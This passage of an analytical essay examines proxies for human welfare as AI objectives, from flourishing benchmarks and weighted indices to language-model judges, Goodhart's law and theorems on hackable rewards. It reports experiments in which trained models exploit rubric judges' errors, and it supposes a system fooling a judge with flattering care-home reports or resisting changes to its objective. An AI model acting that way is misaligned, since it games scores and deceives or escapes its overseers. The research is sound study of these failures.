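These scores are hard to interpret, as the results for character show. Each factual question describes two actions, such as phoning one's mother throughout a work shift and helping a friend escape from prison, and the model has to choose which are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. There are four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-4o mini got 6%, although its advice on character scored 85. A score so far below chance probably reflects trouble with the question format more than bad moral judgement, but it lowered the model's combined score for character to 34.

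All these figures describe answers, and nobody checked whether the advice helped anyone. Hilliard and colleagues note that checking would require following people over time. *Positive Alignment* makes the same criticism of tests that pose one question at a time, and proposes studying whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent on it. For example, a tutor could count as successful only if the student later managed without help.

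### What a bad score costs

The benchmark combines its seven scores using the geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, because an ordinary average lets high scores hide a low one. If a model scores 90 in six dimensions and 20 in the seventh, its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is about 73. A score of 0 in any dimension would make the geometric mean 0, however high the other scores were.

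The benchmark also takes a geometric mean within each dimension. On faith, o3 scored 74 for facts, 43 for advice and 25 for tangential remarks, which gives a score of 43.

The geometric mean makes it harder for a model to compensate for poor performance in one dimension with excellence in another, but it does not prevent this, contrary to what Hilliard and colleagues say. In the example, the geometric mean rises if the bad score falls from 20 to 18 while the six good scores rise from 90 to 92. If the 20 measured how well someone's relationships were going, a system that maximised the geometric mean could still let them get worse.

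Rankings by geometric mean also depend on where the scale puts zero. Suppose Ann scores 50 for both health and relationships, while Ben scores 90 for health and 30 for relationships. Their geometric means are 50 and about 52, so Ben ranks higher. If the designers had put zero where 20 is now, Ann would score 30 for both, and Ben would score 70 and 10. Ann would then lead by 30 to about 26, although neither life had changed. An ordinary average puts Ben ahead on both scales. Money has a natural zero, but it is hard to say what zero friendship or zero meaning would be.

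For o3, the leading model, the benchmark's choice of dimensions mattered more than its choice of average. The arithmetic mean of o3's seven scores is 73 and the geometric mean is 72, but leaving out faith would have raised the geometric mean to 78.

### The same answers under a Christian rubric

Gloo later built a version of the benchmark that scores answers by Christian standards. First, a panel of experts reviewed the original questions and found too many factual ones on subjects such as faith and character. Gloo cut the set to 807 questions, of which 43% are factual, and revised the judges' roles. On the new general version, o3 scored 84, up from 72. Most of that rise presumably came from the changes to the test, since the model was nominally the same.

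*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) then compared the general and Christian scores of 20 models. The seven dimensions and the questions stayed the same, but the judges applied different criteria. The average score fell from 78 to 61. Faith fell from 79 to 48, while health fell by only 5 points. Grok 4 fell from joint first by the general criteria to joint eighth by the Christian ones, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from joint sixth to first.

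One example concerns someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer describes forgiveness as a tool for the person's own healing and suggests journaling or seeing a therapist. It scores well on the general criteria but poorly on the Christian ones, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral duty. An answer that cites the Bible and recommends prayer and talking to a pastor gets a high Christian score. Both answers might help the person forgive, but the two sets of criteria are based on different reasons for forgiving.

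Skytland and colleagues conclude that AI models are not neutral between worldviews but default to "Procedural Secularism", meaning that they avoid religious claims, put individual autonomy first and use the language of therapy. They are right that the general criteria embody a view of the good life too. But the fall in scores doesn't show that the models serve Christians badly. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that models can give explicitly Christian answers when asked, and the person in the example never mentioned her religion. A system trained to maximise the Christian score would recommend prayer to an atheist as readily as to a churchgoer.

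Skytland and colleagues tell readers to treat the scores as comparisons, and they don't claim that everyone should accept the Christian criteria. Their results still count against the idea that wide agreement on a list of domains settles what to maximise. An atheist and a priest may both list "meaning" but disagree about whether a life of successful self-expression has any. By June 2026 Gloo had tested 36 models by the Christian criteria, according to its *Flourishing AI Initiative*. None scored above 78, and the average for faith was 50.

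### Return on Flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues score advice, but Ruan and colleagues want to score what an AI system does to people's lives. Their 2026 proposal covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It departs from VanderWeele's list by including the health of ecosystems and by giving character no dimension of its own. They combine the six dimensions in a weighted sum:

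F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Each pair or trio of letters stands for a dimension, in the order above, and each ω is the weight of that dimension. The weights add up to 1 and are supposed to reflect what society considers important. Another version adds up people's flourishing and can give some people extra weight, for instance to reduce inequality.

VanderWeele relies on surveys, which Ruan and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They would add indicators that organisations can track continuously, such as sickness absence, divorce rates and the percentage of people who practise mindfulness. These indicators are easy to game. An employer can reduce sickness absence by making staff afraid to stay at home, or increase mindfulness practice by making it compulsory. Ruan and colleagues warn that some indicators are ambiguous even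 without gaming, since greater use of mental health services may mean worse health or better access to care.

A weighted sum also lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another, and the weights determine whether the total rises or falls. Suppose a company moves its staff to higher-paid night shifts, which raises their financial well-being by 12 points and lowers their relational well-being by 9. With equal weights of one-sixth, F rises by half a point, so the change counts as an improvement. If relationships have a weight of 0.25 and finances 0.15, the same change lowers F by 0.45.

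Weighting every dimension equally does not avoid the choice of weights, because the result depends on how the designer divides the list. Splitting relationships into friendship and family would give human company two shares of the total instead of one. A survey could ask people how much each dimension matters to them, but their answers would differ, and some philosophers deny that goods like these can be traded off at a fixed rate.

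For an AI system, Ruan and colleagues propose an objective that combines flourishing with what companies already pursue:

R = αΠ + βF

Π stands for profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. They suggest that β should approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. But a higher β doesn't ensure this, because nothing in the formula makes α shrink as β grows. Whether flourishing dominates also depends on the units of Π. With both weights at 1, a plan that adds £1,000 of profit and lowers F by 5 points scores +995 if the company measures profit in pounds, but −4.999 if it uses millions of pounds.

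Even if engineers put profit and flourishing on comparable scales and made the weights add up to 1, a large enough gain in profit would still outweigh a loss of flourishing. With a weight of 0.1 on profit (α) and 0.9 on flourishing (β), a 10-point gain in profit would offset a loss of about 1.1 points in flourishing. If the profit term (Π) measured engagement, a chatbot could raise its total score by keeping users talking, even if their relationships suffered slightly.

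To compare projects, Ruan and colleagues use Return on Flourishing:

RoF = ΔF / C

RoF is ΔF/C, where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the cost. Suppose a leaflet campaign adds 1 unit of flourishing at a cost of 1, while a clinic adds 50 at a cost of 100. The leaflets have a return of 1 and the clinic a return of 0.5, so a system that maximised RoF would choose the leaflets over the clinic, even with a budget of 100 and nothing else to spend it on.

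The ratio would rank the two projects correctly if the government could repeat the leaflet campaign 100 times with the same effect, because that would add 100 units for the price of the clinic. Most projects can't be repeated like that, so the usual remedy is to maximise the total gain within the budget, or to subtract from each project's gain the flourishing that its cost could have bought elsewhere. If each unit of cost could have bought 0.3 units, the leaflets would have a net gain of 0.7 and the clinic a net gain of 20.

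The ratio gives even stranger results when a project does harm. A project that lowers flourishing by 10 has a return of −1 if it costs 10 and −0.1 if it costs 100, so wasting money improves its score. Ruan and colleagues' formula for ΔF is also flourishing after the project minus flourishing before it, so if a recession ended in the meantime, the project would get credit for the recovery. In the text, however, they say evaluators should compare the result with what would have happened without the project.

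### Five conditions before approval

Ruan and colleagues see the danger of letting one dimension pay for another, and they don't want anyone to approve an AI system just because it has a positive RoF. They would normally require five things:

- The system produces a positive return compared with not using it.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group of people who are substantially affected suffers an unacceptable loss.
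- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

In a hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay, and then test it again.

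These conditions would also stop the night shifts, since the verdict on them depended on the weights. But a threshold alone protects poorly against a system that searches hard for high scores. If the minimum for relationships is 40 and people are now at 70, the system can lower their score by up to 30 points whenever doing so raises the total. The condition about unacceptable losses might prevent this, but someone has to decide which losses are unacceptable. Ruan and colleagues would leave that to the people affected and to ethical and legal requirements, not to the company alone.

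With these conditions in place, F is one test among several rather than the objective function, and people apply the other tests. Ruan and colleagues accept this when they describe RoF as a decision aid and not "an autonomous scalar objective", and they repeat in their conclusion that it is not a ready-made universal reward function. This is in tension with their call to embed flourishing "directly" in the objective functions of AI systems. The proposal is sensible as a checklist for managers and would catch harms that a profit calculation misses, but the formulas alone would not catch them.

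### Who gets to define a good life

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes the wider case for flourishing as a goal. It argues that AI safety work has focused on preventing harm, and that a system can obey every prohibition without doing anyone much good. A good doctor, by comparison, promotes health as well as treating disease. Prohibitions become harder to write as AI systems act in more kinds of situations, because nobody can list every harm in advance. A system that aimed at people's good might avoid some harms that no rule mentions, such as slowly making a user dependent on it.

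The argument gives designers a reason to measure many parts of life, because a system that aims only at happiness or productivity may distort the others. It doesn't show that they can measure flourishing well enough to train a system on it. The paper concludes that flourishing is too varied to reduce to a single reward signal, which counts against using either the weighted sum or the geometric mean as a final objective.

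It also opposes letting any central authority, whether a government or a few AI companies, define the good life. Knowledge of what suits people is scattered among them, and they make different trade-offs, so a central definition would end in paternalism or worse. The paper compares writing such a definition to drafting a contract that covers every future situation, which lawyers have never managed. It accepts more central control over safety, where people agree more about what to prevent.

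The paper proposes that companies supply adaptable models, to which communities or individual users would add their own values. For instance, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. The models would still have to respect some widely shared values, such as physical safety, relationships and the ability to make one's own choices, though the paper admits that not every culture accepts even these. Somebody would have to set those limits centrally. They would matter most to people who didn't choose the package and can't switch to another, such as the homeschooled child.

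Keeping the dimensions separate doesn't remove the need to weigh them. Van der Maden and colleagues ask how the designers of a site like Reddit should trade users' autonomy against their social connection, and any change to the site will favour one or the other. *Positive Alignment* would let users decide where possible. But a user can change her weights, and a system can influence how she changes them. If she cares most about friendship, which is hard for a machine to provide, the system could raise her score by persuading her to care more about money.

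## A language model as the judge of what is good

An index needs weights because it turns each part of life into a number and then combines the numbers. A person can judge without weights whether a friend is better off after moving to better-paid night shifts and hardly seeing her children. Language models can make such judgments too, so a designer could describe a good life in ordinary words and have a model score outcomes against the description. This is the strongest challenge to the view that nobody can specify welfare, because the model would judge the cases the description leaves out.

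### From written principles to a score

Companies already use written principles in training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, its family of language models. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers and new answers that fit the document's values. Anthropic can then train later versions on this data. The constitution describes how an assistant should behave and does not give a formula for users' welfare. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match it.

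Rubric-based reinforcement learning turns written standards into a number more directly. A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a particular request, each with a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that repeats four steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to a request.
2. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
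3. A program combines these decisions into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The score is

(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) ÷ (sum of all weights)

with minus signs ignored. Suppose a man asks about a sudden, severe headache. The rubric gives 5 points for telling him to seek urgent care, 3 for explaining the possible causes and −2 for guessing at a diagnosis. An answer that only sends him to hospital scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. If the group's average is 0.5, training makes answers like this one more likely.

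A designer pursuing welfare this way would write criteria for how well a life is going, then have a language model use them to score descriptions of what happened to people. The Flourishing AI Benchmark already uses a model to judge advice, but only as a test, whereas here the scores would shape the system's behaviour.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to providing an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes described in text about as well as an ordinary person does. He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues, whose organisation was by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had expected such a function to be hard to obtain. He repeatedly said he was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values. A machine can understand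 human values without providing such a function, because it might lie about what it understands or say nothing.

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. He forgot to ask for her to be alive and unhurt, and a longer wish would still leave something out. A language model can rank a safe rescue above a fatal one without being given a list of these conditions. It can also tell a molecular smiley face from a happy person, a case Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

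The function needs little new code, since a programmer only has to send the model a description of an outcome and ask how good it is. Barnett said that getting a system to pursue what the function rates highly was still unsolved. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human welfare or that making AI safe was now easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished between getting human values into a machine's predictions and getting them into its preferences, and said that the complexity of wishes makes the second task harder. He compared a model that predicts human judgements well to a smoother ball bearing for a perpetual-motion machine. A working machine might use such a bearing, but rough bearings were never the main obstacle to building one. A note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of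 Wishes* makes the same distinction. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that the institute had never considered such a function an important part of the problem. He argued that preferences are harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs and its predictions fail, whereas a machine with bad preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. Another participant in the debate objected that engineers can penalise bad behaviour during training as well as bad predictions. However, they can do this only if they or their judge recognise the behaviour as bad.

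Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good to pursue when a powerful system optimises them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could find such concepts directly either. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and did not think MIRI's earlier essays had demanded it.

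### Two meanings of "human values"

Another participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when someone asks about their values or what they would do in some situation. MIRI meant what people would endorse after full reflection, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Both GPT-4 and a stranger in the street can report the first. Working out the second might take new moral ideas that are as hard to find as new scientific ones, and the participant doubted that it was even coherent.

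A language model trained only on ancient Roman writing might have predicted Roman opinions about slavery very accurately, and a machine that maximised the model's ratings of what is good would have preserved slavery.

Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's full ambition went beyond matching an ordinary person's judgement. But Yudkowsky had also discussed a more modest machine that would carry out a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing patients, and had expected that even describing the task would be difficult. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on that problem.

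He is right that a function of the first kind now exists, whether or not MIRI expected it to be hard to get. Whether it can serve as an objective depends on how accurate its verdicts are, whether they stay accurate when a system searches for outcomes the judge rates highly, and whether training a system on them gives it the goal of producing good outcomes.

### Does the model know?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how closely three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, matched human experts in judging whether answers in medicine and science met the criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. Those scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests.

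Engineers often use cheaper judges for training, because the judge has to read every answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the majority of the three leading models on 82.9% of its medical judgements and 75.8% of its scientific ones. It mostly erred by giving too much credit. In science, 19.8% of its judgements gave credit when the majority did not, while 4.4% were stricter than the majority.

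These results support Barnett, but they concern fairly narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions a side effect. It is harder to judge whether a woman's life went better after she changed jobs, and human graders would probably agree less about that.

### Does the verdict survive a search?

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still misjudge answers from a system trained to score well with it. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and again with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three leading models rejected.

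| Judge and subject | Agreement with the leading models before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge that is right five times in six can therefore be wrong about most of the new credit it awards, because training favours answers that the judge overrates. The judges tended to give an answer credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a claim it never stated, or for merely being on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger judge, but the kinds of mistake occurred in similar proportions.

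The exploitation also made the answers worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*. They also trained models on GPT-4o-mini's scores, and checked the same answers with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a difficult medical test, the scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini were only more lenient, its scores would be higher throughout, but they would not rise while Claude's fell.

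Both comparisons rely on another model to judge which answers are good. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by planting a known bias in the judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the model being trained learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

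Training without a planted bias raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the two runs where the model did not exploit the bias, it may have needed more time to discover a feature that was rare in that kind of answer.

### When the judge follows the rubric

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

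The leading models also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that higher scores came with longer answers and more false claims, but don't claim to have shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused this.

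Replacing the rubric with an overall verdict from the judge might not solve the problem. The overall verdicts in this study were informative partly because nobody had trained the model to score well on them. If they became the training target, the model could learn to exploit their errors too.

Judging welfare would add another difficulty, because the judge scores a description of people's lives. If a system runs a care home and writes the reports that the judge reads, it can raise its score by looking after the residents better or by writing more positive reports, and the second is usually easier. An independent inspector would help, provided the system could not influence the inspector.

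### Repairs that work, up to a point

The best-supported fix is a better judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the drop in overall quality, rated without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 37.6% of comparisons. Better judges also cost more. The stronger model Yang and colleagues used as a check costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for occasional tests.

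Yang and colleagues' own fix requires almost no extra computation. At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random selection of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a request to keep the comparison fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore no longer raises the score at every step. The table shows the scores the stronger model gave to the largest model they trained.

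| Test | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Dropout works less well when two criteria demand nearly the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies both still earns reward in three steps out of four. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) complements dropout by repairing defects in the rubric before training starts.

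Engineers can also stop training before the answers get worse, but they can't use the judge's own score to decide when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's standards. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the leading models' scores peaked. Stopping when the gap is smallest therefore gives better answers than training further to maximise the judge's score.

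All these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated one of them with models up to about four and a half times as large, and exploitation grew by a similar amount, so larger models did not make the problem worse within that range. This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Judges will improve too, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough to keep up with the systems they score.

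### Does the verdict move the trained system?

A system trained on a judge's scores might learn to pursue people's welfare, or it might learn to pursue high scores. Both aims lead to the same behaviour wherever the judge is right. But suppose the system finds a report that would make the judge rate a miserable care home as excellent. Only a system pursuing high scores would submit it.

The models in these experiments learned to exploit their judges' errors because training rewarded them for it, so this behavior doesn't show what they would do in a new situation or whether they have aims in any deep sense. A system can also understand what people value without pursuing it, like the maker of titanium cubes described on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

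The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply to the book, agrees that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated to be honest. But he thinks language models are more likely to acquire the right motives because they learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before engineers start to shape their behaviour. Evolution, by contrast, could not make humans want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history they had no concept of genes.

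Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that people who treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that motives are hard to instil should count the good behaviour as evidence too. This is fair, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when a system has little to gain by behaving badly. Carlsmith also suspects that current models' motives would look strange if anyone understood them properly.

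He thinks an AI with strange motives might still be safe enough. An image classifier can be reliable in ordinary use even if it makes some mistakes no human would, and an assistant that reliably refuses to seize power doesn't need perfect values. But he accepts that a system which pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world almost worthless to humans. He therefore wants engineers to build systems that follow instructions safely rather than ones that maximise their own idea of the good.

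## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight proxies for welfare. Its fourth column lists the main mechanism of Goodhart's law behind each failure. It omits regressional Goodhart, which affects all eight because none of them measures welfare exactly.

| Proxy | What the machine reads | Cheapest way to raise it | Mechanism | Status of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
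| Smiles | Faces, voices and posture | Freeze the face or drug the person | Causal; extremal for molecular smiley faces | Imagined |
| Brain signals | Dopamine or "liking" | Stimulate the brain | Causal | Produced in laboratory rats and in patients with electrodes |
| Surveys | Reported life satisfaction | Persuade people to hope for less | Causal | Imagined |
| Patient satisfaction | Answers after a hospital stay | Give patients the drugs they want | Adversarial | Suspected but unproven |
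| Approval and engagement | Clicks, replies and thumbs-up | Provoke or flatter users | Adversarial for publishers; causal for chatbots | Observed |
| Choices | What people pick | Change what they want | Causal | Imagined, in small mathematical models |
| Composite indices | Several scores combined | Raise the cheapest component | Causal or adversarial | Imagined |
| Language-model judge | A written answer or report | Write what the judge overrates | Causal and extremal | Produced in a laboratory |

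The evidence of failure is strongest for approval, engagement and language-model judges, where feedback is quick and easy to collect and a system already optimises the score. Nobody has given a machine the power to freeze people's faces into smiles or the task of maximising a country's life satisfaction, so the lack of observed failures with those proxies is weak evidence that they are safe.

A better instrument would prevent some of these failures, such as a judge crediting an answer with a claim it never made, but not others. A perfect detector would still report correctly that a paralysed face is smiling, and a perfect survey would still record that a woman who has stopped hoping for much is satisfied.

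### Selecting on error

When a charity picks the villages with the highest survey scores, part of their lead is only error. Let a village's score P be the sum of its true welfare V and an error X. If V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average welfare of villages that score p is

E[V | P = p] = p/2

Welfare's share of the score is Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is welfare, X is the error, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has three times the variance of welfare, welfare makes up a quarter of the score.

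A higher score still means higher expected welfare, however noisy the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore concludes that if true quality falls while the score rises, either the errors are not this kind of noise or another mechanism is at work.

The gain can disappear when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The table shows the average welfare of the villages the charity selects as it raises the minimum score.

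| Minimum score | Average welfare with bell-curve error | Average welfare with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

A village with a welfare of 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, while an average village needs an error of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better village is about 15,000 times as likely to reach 10. If they are heavy-tailed, its chance is 1 in 81, compared with 1 in 100 for the average village. With heavy-tailed errors and a threshold of 100, one unit of welfare improves the chance by just 2%, so choosing villages by score is almost no better for the charity than choosing at random.

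Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the proxy score required for selection rises, the average welfare of the selected cases returns to the ordinary average if welfare and error are independent, welfare has a finite average, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than welfare's. If the error's tail is light enough and welfare has no upper limit, the selected cases' average welfare instead grows without limit.

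Heavy tails also defeat the penalty that chatbot training often imposes for drifting from the original behaviour. The penalty usually depends on the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, averaged over the new system's actions. Suppose training raises the chance that a chatbot gives a certain answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.0004, but if the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a score of 100,000, the chatbot's average score rises by about 10. Kwa and his co-authors prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a system can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

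The researchers then tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers did not search every possible text, and the guarantee for light tails also assumes that error is independent of quality.

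Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate that assumption. For example, suppose the error affects only villages whose welfare is within one standard deviation of the average, and varies twice as much as welfare does. Almost all the extreme scores then come from those villages. However high the charity sets the threshold, it selects villages at most about one standard deviation better than average.

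### Leaving out freedom

A proxy can measure some parts of welfare perfectly and omit the rest. Suppose a system has 12 units of resources to divide among a person's health, companionship and freedom, but its objective leaves out freedom. It gives 6 units each to health and companionship and none to freedom. The table compares this with an equal split under two assumptions about how the three parts combine to produce welfare.

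| Health, company, freedom | Welfare as the product | Welfare as the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

If welfare is the product of health, company and freedom, no amount of health or company makes up for having no freedom. If it is the sum of their square roots, more health and company partly make up for it, and the person loses only about 18% of the possible welfare. The harm done by the same omission therefore depends on how well one good can substitute for another.

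*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited. The paper proves that if the robot's search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. For example, if the objective included health but not freedom, then as long as any freedom was left, the robot could raise its score by trading a little of it for more health.

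Under the conditions of the main theorem, optimising the incomplete objective is guaranteed to eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, however low. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of welfare, the feasible states with at least that much welfare must form a compact set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the square-root example, freedom cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss to about 1.1.

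The compactness condition holds, for instance, if welfare and resource use are each sums of separate parts, every extra unit of a good uses at least some minimum of resources, and its benefit relative to the resources used shrinks towards zero. This plausibly describes many good things in life. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the recommender optimised any two of the four, total value could rise at first but eventually fell below its starting level.

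An index of flourishing with many dimensions leaves out less, but it does not escape the theorem if it omits anything people value.

The paper also offers two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that it cannot make its gains by reducing them. If someone starts with 5 units of health, 3 of company and 4 of freedom, the product is 60, and the robot can raise it to 64 by moving one unit from health to company while leaving freedom at 4. But this is hard to do when nobody has listed all the omitted attributes. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The person must also remain able to change the objective, which a robot might have a reason to prevent.

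Designers can also include too much in an objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can make a system neglect the end. Suppose a family's savings matter only because they can pay for a reunion. A system earns 1 point for each day that the family has plenty of savings, and 100 points when the family spends them on a reunion. Rebuilding the savings takes 200 days, so holding reunions earns an average of about half a point a day, and the system does better by never letting the family spend the money.

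### Why the right ranking isn't enough

An ideal proxy would never reward a change for the worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks at least one pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in the opposite order to the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If its objective counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. An objective that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. That objective sometimes scores a worse set of rooms the same as a better one, but never higher.

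This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, it cleans 1.5 rooms but scores only 0.5, while a robot that cleans only the attic cleans one room and scores 1.

A proxy can fail in the same way even if it never scores unequal outcomes as equal. Suppose three care plans are truly worth 10, 6 and 0, and a survey scores them 10, 4 and 0. The survey ranks the plans correctly, but a coin toss between the best and worst plans has an expected value of 5 on either scale. The coin toss is therefore worse than the middle plan by true value (5 against 6) but better by survey score (5 against 4). When outcomes are uncertain, a proxy has to get the sizes of the differences right as well as the order, and satisfaction scores often don't.

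Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, and the other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if the system can choose only among policies that score nearly as well as possible. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

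Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to an excellent outcome that the system would never have found. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. A system that maximised the faulty survey would still choose the best of the three plans, the one worth 10.

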